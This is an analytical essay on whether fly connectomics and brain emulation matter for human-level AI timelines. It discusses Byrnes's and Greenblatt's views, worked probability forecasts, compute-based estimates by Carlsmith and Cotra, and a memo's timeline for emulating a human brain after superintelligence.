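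Nobody has emulated the worm or a human brain in the forty years since the worm's connectome was published in 1986. An optimist could have made the same argument about the worm then.

The pace of mapping doesn't suggest that a human map is near either. Going from the worm's 302 neurons to the fly's 139,255, an increase of about 460 times, took 38 years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, which is equivalent to about 2.2 successive 460-fold increases. At the same pace, a human map would arrive around 2107, 83 years after the fly's. That date is unreliable because it is based on only two maps and the methods are improving quickly. But anyone who expects a human map soon is relying on those new methods, not on the existence of the fly's map.

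### "Nobody can explain a fly, so human-level AI is far away"

This argument assumes that people must understand a brain before they can build anything as intelligent as one. The history of AI so far suggests they don't have to, since developers have built systems that prove famous theorems without first understanding how a fly's brain works.

They cannot fully explain their own systems either. As Patel pointed out to Marblestone, researchers can inspect every number inside a language model, yet nobody really knows why it is intelligent.

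A fly may also be a poor guide to how hard it is to find the human brain's learning algorithm. Most of a fly's wiring is innate, so explaining its behaviour means explaining many specialised circuits. If the cortex uses one general method to learn many different things, someone could discover that method before much of the fly's brain is understood.

A better argument for long timelines is that current AI may lack some way of learning that brains have, and that neuroscientists may be far from finding it. This could well be true, but it would delay human-level AI only if developers need that way of learning to build it.

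### A forecast in three cases

To see how much the fly matters, we can split a forecast according to what human-level AI turns out to require:

- **Current methods suffice.** Developers get there by improving and enlarging today's systems.
- **AI needs a brain-like learning algorithm.** Today's methods stall, and someone has to find a way of learning closer to the brain's.
- **AI needs emulation.** Nothing short of copying a brain works.

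The chance of human-level AI by a given date is then the sum of each case's weight multiplied by the chance of success in that case. The table shows this calculation for the end of 2036. The numbers are only illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

| Case | Weight | Chance by the end of 2036 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods suffice | 60% | 80% | 48.0% |
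| AI needs a brain-like learning algorithm | 38% | 30% | 11.4% |
| AI needs emulation | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Total | 100% | | 59.4% |

Emulation gets little weight because AI already does so much without it. If a copied brain can be intelligent, some set of rules produces that intelligence, and it would be odd if people could copy those rules but never find another set that worked.

Now suppose that we hear some news:

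| News | What changes in the forecast | Change in the total, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A team emulates a fly perfectly | Chance in the emulation case rises from 1% to 5% | +0.08 |
| Someone proves that fly emulation is hopeless | Chance in the emulation case falls from 1% to 0% | −0.02 |
| A fly circuit reveals a useful principle of learning | Chance in the brain-like case rises from 30% to 35% | +1.9 |
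| Current methods stop improving | Weights become 30%, 67% and 3% | −15.3 |

A perfect copy of a fly would be a historic achievement, but it would change this forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if it made human emulation by 2036 certain, the total forecast would rise by only two percentage points, because emulation has a weight of 2 per cent.

Someone much more sceptical of current AI might choose weights of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The total is then 26.3 per cent, and a perfect fly emulation adds 1.2 percentage points, which is still a small change because a fly is so far from a human.

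New results on the fly could also change the weights, but probably not by much. A successful emulation would show that copying a brain works, but it wouldn't show that copying is the only approach that works.

Nobody knows how the cortex learns, and what this implies for timelines also depends on whether current methods are enough to reach human-level AI. If they are, it implies nothing about the date. Developers still have to make AI better at long, open-ended work, but they can do that without knowing how people do it. In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also might not, an uncertainty unrelated to neuroscience.

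Our ignorance of how the brain works would delay human-level AI if it requires emulation, because a copy that can learn needs the cortex's plasticity rules, which govern how connections between neurons change. If human-level AI instead requires a brain-like algorithm, that ignorance makes the arrival date more uncertain but not necessarily distant.

### Could someone find the algorithm suddenly?

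In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that the human cortex proves it exists. On this view, the cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm, made of about 100 million repeating units, that starts from random values. The same brain design let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which existed when it evolved. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Byrnes infers that the algorithm is compact enough for a small group to discover.

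Byrnes sets a demanding standard for human-level AI. One test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Byrnes expects that language models will never pass this test. He estimates that the new kind of AI will take "probably 5 to 25 years", but stresses that nobody knows. In *My AGI safety research* (2026), published on 4 December, he still holds that the cortex's algorithm is more powerful than language models.

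More unusually, Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will look irrelevant until just before it becomes superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. Going from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years.

It would also need little computing power. Byrnes guesses that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Ten H100 chips, each doing about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision calculations a second, could finish in about 23 days if they ran at full speed. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford those chips.

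Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that weaker versions of the algorithm should come first. Developers would combine these with language models and run them on huge clusters of chips long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Greenblatt added that language models also have a simple core that a 30-page guide could explain, but developers needed years to turn that core into today's systems.

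Another commenter argued from evolution. Evolution works in small steps, and each step has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that help individually. Researchers who found some of them would see some benefit. But somebody else pointed out that this may not apply to copying a finished product. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one part by part may find that it does nothing until the last part is in place.

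Both sides cite the history of Go, but the evidence from it is mixed. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to beyond the best in roughly 25 hours. But the field as a whole had taken many years to get programs through the range of human ability. Greenblatt's view seems to us more likely to describe how AI usually develops, though one exception would be enough to make Byrnes right.

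Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree more about how much warning we would get than about when brain-like AI will arrive. If Greenblatt is right, we should see partly successful brain-like systems first, so their absence today is modest evidence that a fully successful one won't arrive next year. On Byrnes's view, their absence is almost no evidence either way.

To explain how an important insight could stay hidden for so long, Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a $1 million prize. A mathematician and a language model have since found one. This supports the idea that a famous problem can be solved with little warning, but it also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. If they can help solve a problem like that, they might also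 help find a better learning algorithm. In Epoch AI's test, though, models were poor at inventing a training method, so this hasn't happened yet.

### What neuroscience's long failure tells us

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. The reader asked why anyone would find it in the next five or ten years if language models stalled. The reply was that researchers have only recently been able to afford the computing power to test such ideas.

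How much this matters depends on how many years of failure we count. Suppose that finding the algorithm is either fairly easy, with a 10 per cent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 per cent chance, and that we initially think these are equally likely. The chance of 20 years without a discovery is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12 per cent, if the problem is easy, and 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82 per cent, if it is hard. After 20 failed years, the probability that it is easy therefore falls from 50 per cent to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.82), or about 13 per cent.

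| Years of serious failed attempts | Probability that the problem is "easy" | Chance of a discovery in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37% |
| 5 | 38% | 31% |
| 20 | 13% | 17% |

If we count only the last five years of failed search, because earlier researchers lacked the computers they needed, the chance of a discovery within ten years is 31 per cent, close to the 30 per cent in the three-case forecast. If we count 20 years, it falls to 17 per cent. Past failure should therefore lower our estimate somewhat, but it doesn't justify confidence that the algorithm is decades away. The relevant failure is the failure to find a general learning algorithm, and how much of the fly remains unexplained is a poor measure of that.

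More connectomes could still help in this case. Byrnes expects that once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly. Connectomes would add to that evidence. Greenblatt doubts that progress would be so fast.

### Marblestone's ten years

When Patel asked about timelines in December 2025, Marblestone tentatively suggested the "10-year-ish range". Marblestone had no strong argument that language models would fail, and doubted them mainly because they are "weirdly different" from brains. GPT-5's results looked good but came from what seemed the wrong kind of system. They would have fit Marblestone's theory if they had come from systems that plan with a model of the world and learn from rewards, as Marblestone thinks brains do.

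That is a reasonable hunch, but we don't think it should carry much weight. Language models have improved a great deal since the interview without becoming noticeably more like brains, so the lack of resemblance hasn't limited them much so far.

Marblestone's range matters more for deciding which neuroscience to fund. If human-level AI arrives within a couple of years, he accepts that connectomes will make little difference to its development. If it takes about ten, researchers might have time to map a mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks this would take a concerted effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars. The results might influence how developers design an AI's rewards. In both scenarios, the maps have at most a small effect on when human-level AI arrives.

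### Forecasts based on the brain's computing power

An earlier generation of forecasts did rely on the brain, but on its computing power rather than its wiring. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many calculations per second a computer would need to match a human brain. One approach, the "mechanistic method", multiplies three numbers:

calculations per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × calculations per spike

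If the human brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and each spike requires 1 to 100 calculations, then matching the brain would take between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> calculations a second. Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

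Also in 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used such figures to forecast when AI would transform the world. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, and then when developers could afford it. A 30-year-old has lived about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, a brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations by that age. At the other extreme, repeating all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution might take 10<sup>41</sup>. For most of her estimates, which fell between these, Cotra assumed that developers would train a large neural network with methods like those of 2020. Her median forecast was around 2050.

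These forecasts left the problem of the missing algorithm unsolved and assumed that, with enough computing power, some kind of search would find what people could not design. Evolution, for example, found the human brain by trying out variations, and training finds a network's weights by adjusting them repeatedly.

The lowest estimate was too low for the methods developers used. GPT-4's training took about 20 times as many calculations as a brain does in 30 years, and GPT-4 was not human-level. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes instead treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what a good enough algorithm would need. Both views can be right, since GPT-4 shows only that its own algorithm needed more computation.

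The broader assumption has held up much better. Developers gave neural networks more computing power and better training, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had designed. The median date now looks too late, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040. We can't properly judge the forecast until the event happens, but more recent forecasts have also tended to be too late.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

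| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters: length of task AI can do with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |

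The last prediction was the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and it was wrong by about 28 years. Todd's own estimate was a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

Forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the actual score was 40.7. The largest error was on a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

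Todd's results are a reason to raise the chance of success if current methods suffice, and perhaps also the chance that they do suffice. They don't prove that human-level AI is close, because benchmarks and revenue don't measure everything people can do. But they are far more informative about timelines than the fly connectome, because they concern the systems that might reach human level.

### Emulation after human-level AI

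AI already influences connectomics more than connectomics influences AI. Tracing software has greatly reduced the work of proofreading neurons, and better AI would reduce it further. In the other direction, the LessWrong memo on brain emulation roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists would bring it forward by about a day.

The memo then asks how soon a human emulation could follow if a superintelligent AI arrived tomorrow and took over all the thinking. Much of the work is physical, and the main stages have to happen in order:

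| Stage | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments |
| Emulate a mouse and check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain and reconstruct it | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

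These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives a minimum of roughly six months if almost everything works the first time, but describes over a year as more realistic. A faster scan would also cost more, because finishing in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes, four times as many as finishing in a year.

The estimate could be too long if AI found a much faster way to scan a brain, or could simulate molecules well enough to replace most of the experiments. According to the memo, a fundamentally better scanning method probably doesn't exist, but its author admits to not having looked very hard. The estimate could also be too short, because a copy with slightly wrong plasticity rules might behave normally for weeks before drifting away from the original. However intelligent the team, observing a year of the copy's behaviour would take a year unless the copy ran faster than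 real time. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team that failed to record something important could not scan that brain again.

People would also need a reason to pay for brain emulation. According to the memo, an hour of work from an emulated person would cost an estimated $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. To transform the economy, AI would have to compete with the professional on cost. Someone might still want a copy of a particular person, but few would want one just to get work done.
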